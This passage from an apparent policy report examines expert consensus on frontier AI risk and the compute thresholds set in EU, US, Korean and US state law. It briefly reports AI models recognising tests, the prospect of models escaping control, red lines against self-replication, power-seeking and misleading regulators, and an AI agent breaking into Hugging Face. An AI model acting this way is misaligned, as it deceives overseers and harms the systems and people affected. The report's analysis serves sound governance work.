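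The regulators did need experts to agree that each hazard could be measured and that it caused disease at some level of exposure. Instruments can measure exposure in micrograms, parts per million or rem, and studies of exposed people link each hazard to disease. The experts disagreed mainly about how low an exposure still causes harm. If they had disagreed about whether benzene causes leukaemia at all, OSHA could not have produced its estimate of 95 deaths per thousand, however cautious its assumptions.

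Broader agreement still made the regulators' choices easier to defend. The advisory committee's unanimous view that 12 micrograms was too high helped the EPA explain why it had reversed its 2020 decision, even though the committee could not agree on a replacement.

The choice of number also depended heavily on the statutes, in which Congress stated an aim and named who must pursue it. The wording of the aim affected how much proof the regulator needed. The EPA could set a standard below the lowest level at which its key studies found harm because its statute called for a margin of safety, whereas OSHA had to show a significant risk at the existing limit before changing it. Agencies must also give reasons that a court can examine. A court sent back the 15 microgram standard in 2009 under this requirement. The EPA has since failed to get the 9 microgram standard overturned in court, and the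 same requirement means it would have to justify any weaker standard with evidence about health.

A disputed number is easier to accept if regulators have to review it regularly. The EPA must review its particle standard every five years and has changed it twice since 1997, both times after new studies. OSHA has no such timetable, and its benzene limit is the same as in 1987. The drawback of regular review is that each new administration gets a chance to reopen the question, as the EPA's changes of position since 2020 show.

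A legislature could write nearly all of this into a law on frontier AI, including the aim, the decision-maker, the duty to give reasons and the date of the next review. But a law cannot produce the studies that connect a measurable quantity to harm, so the legislature would have to rely on what AI experts know.

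## What do experts on frontier AI agree on?

Most experts on frontier AI accept that it can cause serious harm and that some of this harm is already happening. They disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and they have little evidence of how well the available safeguards work. They share some views about the qualities a legal threshold should have, but nobody has shown that they agree on where to set it.

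### Two international reports

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in Britain in 2023. Bengio and colleagues say that more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a full draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept, so governments had less control over the text than they have over an IPCC summary. The United States backed the first edition but not the 2026 edition.

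The United Nations panel worked faster. It wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters. Its 40 members, who took up their posts in February 2026, come from 37 countries and include computer scientists, economists, doctors, a philosopher and a journalist. They declare a "broad consensus", but none of them has to endorse every point. The General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from their work. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

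Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the members moved towards the centre. The text is therefore useful for finding a minimum that all sides accept, as the Dutch courts did with the IPCC's range. But the panel gave no range, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. When a journalist asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, Ressa's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence.

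The two reports give a similar picture of what experts know:

| Subject | Established | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs | How large the risk is, and how far a lack of materials still stops attackers |
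| Loss of control | No known method guarantees that AI agents obey instructions, and models increasingly recognise tests | Whether and when models could escape human control for good |
| Jobs | AI will probably automate many kinds of knowledge work | Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones |
| Safeguards | Users can still sometimes get round them | How well most rules and company policies work in practice |

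The row on weapons matters most for a capability threshold. Experts agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. OSHA could estimate how many extra deaths followed from a given exposure to benzene, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how many extra attacks would follow if a model gave novices a given amount of help.

A judge would be wrong to treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the United Nations panel behind the other. Two more members of that panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report he chairs, which the panel cites repeatedly. The conference resolutions in *Urgenda* had a similar weakness, since they all drew on one IPCC report.

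### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best-known figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those contacted, had all published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

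Journalists turned this into a single view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls a run of headlines that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But a median is only the middle answer, and the mean shows how much it hides. Suppose everyone in the lower half had answered exactly 5 per cent. The upper half would then have to average 27.4 per cent to produce the overall mean:

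(5 + 27.4) ÷ 2 = 16.2

Half the researchers thought such an outcome unlikely, giving it a chance of 5 per cent or less, while the other half presumably put it, on average, above one in four. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across several versions of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. A regulator who adopted 5 per cent as "the expert estimate" would represent neither group well.

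The question also had no end date, which a risk threshold needs. A 5 per cent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 200 a year, but over a century it is about 1 in 2,000. Both annual figures are above the 1 in 10,000 that British nuclear regulators treat as unacceptable. That comparison doesn't settle whether the AI risk is unacceptable, because nuclear engineers can work from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas the AI researchers had no past cases to count.

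AI researchers can look almost unconcerned about existential risk when a survey words the question differently. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a newer and larger survey by University College London, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that about 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent) and misinformation (9 per cent).

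Karanam presents this as a corrective to talk of extinction, and it does show that most researchers think first of other problems. But it is little evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of it may still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. Karanam also gives no response rate, so it is hard to know how well the sample represents the field.

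A third method, the *Delphi* study, produced more alarming answers. Experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In one such study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual.

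"Catastrophe" here covered very different events, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Treating these two as equally bad would value each death at $100,000, a small fraction of the $5.2 million per cancer implied by the American nuclear regulator's example. Experts could give the same answer whether they expected an expensive cyberattack or a deadly pandemic, though a lawmaker would probably respond differently to the two threats.

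### Specialists and forecasters

AI specialists know more about the technology, but they may not be good at putting probabilities on rare events. Researchers have therefore compared them with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions across many subjects. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

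There is no obvious reason to believe either the experts or the superforecasters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to reward accuracy.

The United Nations panel cites an exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters predicted American productivity growth. The economists' median forecast was about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, or up to 2 per cent if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained when everyone assumed the same speed of AI progress, because the participants differed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI. If the same is true of disagreements about AI's harms, better measurements of what models can do would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

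Experts' views also change quickly. The median date for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or repeating an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel repeatedly, so it can see when individuals change their minds. However, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), which compares the answers of 241 language models with those of human researchers, still uses the 2023 survey as its benchmark.

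### What would reduce the risk?

The experts in the Delphi study estimated that practical countermeasures would reduce the number of risks with a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from 18 to five. The remaining five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

There is much less evidence that particular measures work. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that people rarely measure the instruments' effects. Bengio and colleagues favour combining several safeguards because each sometimes fails. That approach is sensible, but it doesn't establish how many safeguards are enough for a given model.

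Experts agree more easily on what to study than on the answers. The Singapore Consensus, for example, is a joint statement on research priorities. According to Bommasani, experts also broadly accept that the right question about releasing a model anyone can download is how much risk the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, though they still disagree about the answer.

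### Where should a threshold lie?

The most direct evidence comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a study by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 experts, and 166 took part, a response rate of 43.8 per cent. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, the participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Selected average scores were:

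| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| There should be a risk threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| It is unclear which safeguards suit which capabilities | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds can identify models that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
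| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly bar deployment | 0.00 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

None of the statements proposed a value, such as 10^25 operations or a one in a million chance of a thousand deaths, so the experts in effect agreed on a specification for thresholds that someone else would have to set. They strongly favoured using risk thresholds to trigger further scrutiny before release (1.49), but had no collective view on whether to forbid the release of a model that exceeded one. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable methods for estimating risk.

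The experts did support some limits. They wanted companies to pause development and deployment if a model crossed a "red line", a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27). But someone has to define the red lines first, and the experts offered little help with that. When asked how to justify a risk threshold, they gave nearly equal, lukewarm support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). These methods could easily produce different thresholds.

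The averages also hide differences between sectors. On whether compute thresholds should pick out models for further scrutiny, participants from the private sector averaged −0.17 and everyone else 0.79. The private sector also gave much weaker support to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33. A legislator told only that experts mildly favour compute thresholds would not know that companies, which would have to comply with them, were on average slightly opposed.

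Schuett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their survey. They never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have suggested that they were. Participants may also have understood the main terms differently. The answers are two years old, which is a long time in this field.

### Red lines and signatures

Some scientists have gone further and named the lines. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks, agreed on five, which Schuett and colleagues reprint. In their view, no AI system should be able to:

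- replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to this and helped
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Agreement between scientists from rival powers has some value, particularly since their governments agree on so little about AI. The statement also comes closer to a legal limit than anything in the two international reports, because it describes what models must not be able to do. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" don't specify how much is too much, which is the hardest part of setting a limit. A cyberattack that costs $1 million is serious for a small hospital but trivial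 for a large bank, and a prosecutor would need to know which the signatories meant.

Joint statements are also limited as evidence of consensus because they list who agreed but not how many people declined or were never invited. Some non-signatories are prominent, such as Yann LeCun, who did not sign the October 2026 letter on containment standards. A survey with a known sample is better evidence of how opinion divides.

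### Sceptics and insiders

Some experts doubt that the most important facts are about the models themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly, and think this will set the pace of AI's effects. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. If they are right, a threshold based only on the model leaves out much of what determines harm.

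Their position is less unusual than it may sound. All three contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor and Bommasani as writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser. They agree with the other contributors about much of the evidence but disagree with some of them about what that evidence implies.

Staff at the leading companies disagree about what to do with models they consider unsafe. In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

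These employees have seen models that almost no outside expert has. The United Nations panel points out that government specialists mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and its own figures run only to May 2026. Outside experts may therefore reach a consensus about models that the companies have already surpassed. The employees' fears give lawmakers a reason to demand the evidence behind them, but they are not scientific consensus, because outsiders cannot examine that evidence.

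### Who the experts are

The results of any expert survey depend on who counts as an expert. Grace and colleagues asked people who publish AI research, many of whom know a lot about training models and little about making pathogens. They checked whether some kinds of researchers were more likely to answer, but such checks can only compare known characteristics, and nobody knows how worried the people who ignored the invitation were.

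A small survey from Harvard University shows how much results can depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience of an event on the subject. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. The later date and slightly different wording may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI and extinction are probably more worried than most.

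Experts' financial interests are a further problem. AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best, and those companies would bear the cost of a strict threshold. Experts in the threshold survey strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, although the independent writers had the final say. Safety researchers have an interest too, since alarm about AI helps fund their work. A court would want these interests disclosed before relying on an expert's estimate, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

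### Could AI researchers form a consensus?

Bommasani thinks the field needs an institution that can form a consensus about the evidence, which he distinguishes from producing evidence and synthesising it. Thousands of papers produce evidence, and Bengio's report synthesises it well. The report can record existing agreement, but in his view its writers have no time to create more. International summits are too political to do so. In 2023, American Vice President Kamala Harris said at one that the priority was to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", and two years later her successor, J.D. Vance, said at another that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

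He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take this on. It drew more than 16,000 people from many branches of the field in 2024. He suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates with surveys before and after. His two test cases are thresholds and which evaluations of models to trust. For thresholds, researchers could compare candidate measures by how well they predict harm and how much they cost to collect, and might arrive at a combination that nobody has seriously considered.

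Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy, and that he would limit the process to questions that depend on scientific expertise. That would exclude, for example, whether governments should regulate AI now. The limit is reasonable, but setting a threshold also involves questions that scientific expertise can't settle. Researchers could agree on how well compute predicts a dangerous capability and still have no scientific basis for deciding how much danger to allow.

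A more serious objection is that AI researchers are too divided. Some expect machines to replace all human labour within a few years, while others expect AI to be an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that opponents can still agree on better measurements or on ways to reduce their uncertainty. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because climate scientists had decades of temperature records to debate, while AI researchers study models that companies replace every few months.

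NeurIPS also depends on AI companies for much of its funding, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani believes the conference could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, but if everyone with ties to a large AI company stepped aside from a debate on thresholds, the debate would lose many of the people who know the most about frontier models.

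The United Nations panel's 40 members now negotiate a common text, which goes beyond summarising papers. But they cannot easily speak for a field of many thousands, and so far they have agreed on findings but not on how to measure danger. Bommasani also warns that several bodies seeking consensus in parallel could fragment it, since governments might then choose whichever body suited them.

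## What do the existing compute thresholds in law require?

The US federal government, the European Union, South Korea and several US states set compute thresholds although experts had not agreed on one. They chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations for the most advanced models. Developers whose models exceed these thresholds mostly have to test, document and report.

### Where 10^26 came from

The figure of 10^26 appeared as an example in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a widely read policy paper of July 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the EU's rules, quotes the passage. The paper suggested that "one simple approach" would be to treat any model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic counted in training compute.)

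President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number three months later. The threshold was aimed at models significantly more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, according to Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*. Executive orders usually instruct officials, but this one also placed duties directly on companies, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* noted. Biden imposed those duties under an emergency law from the Korean War.

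The order had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if trained on such data. The order also required reports from owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

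President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then California's legislature had also used the 10^26 threshold in a bill, SB 1047, and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, argued that the 10^26 threshold would exempt models already known to be incapable of critical harm because companies had tested them for hazardous capabilities. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that no publicly available model met California's test at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

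Wiener's reason explains why the threshold should be above the models of 2024, but not why it should be 10^26 rather than, say, 3 × 10^26. The experts KSL quoted did not explain the choice of number either. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the bill, said that compute was "by general consensus" about the best measure available. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, saw "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk. Even if Aguirre was right, agreement on measuring compute would not settle how much of it should have legal consequences.

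### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The European Commission wrote its original 2021 proposal for the AI Act with narrower AI systems in mind. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Spain, which chaired the negotiations among governments, preferred stricter rules only for the more powerful models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, described how Germany and France, supported by Italy, resisted because they wanted to spare their own AI companies some of the regulation.

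Compute thresholds entered the EU AI Act negotiations late. Negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations and settled on 10^25 in December 2023. The highest value was 100,000 times the lowest. These values were negotiating positions, whereas the IPCC's range of 25 to 40 per cent for emissions cuts summarised published studies.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) briefly explains the threshold, saying that it was meant "to capture the most advanced models" and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros.

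Early critics of the EU threshold disagreed about whether it was too high or too low. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) called it too high, because he knew of only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models above it. A few months later, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that it would catch far more companies than the EU expected. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought very few companies had spent the $100 million he associated with the American threshold, but many had spent more than the $10 million he associated with the European one. These views are compatible, because Hacker was counting existing models and Clark was considering which companies could afford to build future ones.

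No expert body appears to have endorsed either 10^25 or 10^26 before lawmakers adopted it. The Commission's own research centre began studying the technical side of these rules only after the political deal. It later published an outside study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The study found "no immediate clear answer" to where the threshold should be, but recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26, mainly because the lower threshold would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. That advice is not the Commission's position, and the study's editors wrote that the field had not yet reached a clear scientific consensus.

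### The European presumption

The AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The legal test for this category is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training compute serves as evidence of these capabilities. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

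A provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market, can estimate training compute in two ways. One uses the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. Ten thousand chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10^25.

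Both methods are approximate, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. They also suggest asking providers for both estimates, because a large gap between the two may reveal a false report. The regulator now relies heavily on what the provider reports. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

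A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. The Commission could therefore hear about a model before training starts, when there is nothing to test yet.

The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The argument must be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Article 52, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

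A provider cannot delay the extra duties by contesting its model's classification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, they end when it informs the provider.

This arrangement needs less expert agreement than a fixed rule would. Lawmakers only had to show that models above 10^25 are likely enough to be among the most capable that their makers should have to prove otherwise. They did not have to show that every such model is dangerous. The Dutch courts similarly used the IPCC's range when they asked the state to justify a smaller cut in emissions.

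### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission may also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of parameters, amount of training data, results on benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and number of users. Under the text agreed in December 2023, lawmakers presumed that a model had a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

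The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the panel to give reasons and at least a simple majority of its members to agree.

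An alert is one of the few ways agreement among AI experts has a defined legal effect. The effect is modest because the Commission "may" then use its powers but does not have to. The panel also votes on individual models, which is easier than agreeing on a general threshold. The law requires a majority rather than consensus, so an alert would be valid even if twenty-nine members disagreed.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Yoshua Bengio and specialists in cyberattacks, model evaluation and compute measurement as members. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

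### Changing the number

Lawmakers called 10^25 an initial threshold. The Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, says the figure should change with technology. It also says the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, should consult scientists, industry and civil society about the figure. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole statute.

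The difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability should fall. But the Act refers to the most advanced models, and these have used more compute each year, which is a reason to raise it. The regulator's capacity is another reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ran from 25 to about 2,000, a very wide range for a regulator planning how many people to hire.

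France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including Bengio supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April it had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The text in force on 27 July 2026, which includes amendments the EU made that month, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

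The Commission can wait much longer under a "when necessary" standard than the EPA can under its five-year deadline, even though AI changes far faster than the science of air pollution.

### What the European rules require

Providers of all general-purpose models have some duties. They must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough guide to which models are general-purpose. Above 10^25, the provider must also:

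- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

Providers of models that anyone can download are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

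The duty to reduce risks is the most demanding of these. The threshold determines who has to act, but as with a duty of care, the Act sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain. A voluntary Code of Practice gives some of the detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

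The Act does not forbid a company to train or release a model merely because it exceeds 10^25 operations. But the Commission can restrict a particular model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that it can also have a model withdrawn. Draft procedural rules would let it keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if it had initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. This power resembles a limit, but its use depends on what the provider did and what the model might do, so the Commission would have to defend its decision with evidence about that model.

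### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026, days before the Commission's powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports. The duty to report serious incidents is meant to ensure that the regulator is told directly.

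On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The requests are not findings of a breach, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

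The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The economist Bertin Martens expects hundreds of models to pass 10^25 in the next few years (UDN, *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力*). If that happens, the unit could examine only a few of them closely, so in practice the regulator would be choosing which models to worry about, a question the threshold was meant to settle.

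### The American states and South Korea

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, sets out principles for thresholds but doesn't argue for or against any particular law. California then passed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Like SB 1047, it uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. Compute used in later fine-tuning counts toward SB 53's threshold.

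The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Fines reach $1 million per violation. From 2027 the state's technology department must advise every year on whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides whether to change them.

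The revenue test replaced SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold. It protects start-ups from paperwork, but it has little to do with danger, because low revenue doesn't make a developer's model any safer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue test. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban.

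Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could make regulators somewhat less dependent on what companies report about themselves.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. A government decree under the Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify models whose developers must assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for any company able to train such a model.

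| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Report safety test results to the government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
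| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
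| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | January 2026 |

The thresholds in the table trigger disclosure, assessment and reporting, so their thin scientific basis is easier to defend than it would be if they were limits on compute. Setting one too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low, because a dangerous model could escape scrutiny. The EU is better protected against this because the Commission can designate models below its threshold as posing systemic risk.

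The federal government also opposes the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so displacing these laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York had opened registration for large developers by November 2026.

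## Does training compute track danger closely enough?

Lawmakers who set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations assumed that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm. Both assumptions are roughly true, but the first holds much less well than it did in 2024. By 2026 Anthropic was building some of the world's strongest models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

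### Counting the operations

The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies to a standard dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token. Two of the six come from running the model forwards, when the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum. The other four come from working backwards to find out how each parameter should change. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

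6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Wrongly counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold instead of below it.

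Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the number of chips used and how long they ran. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would perform about 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. But chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so outsiders have to guess what fraction of full speed they averaged. If it was a third, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

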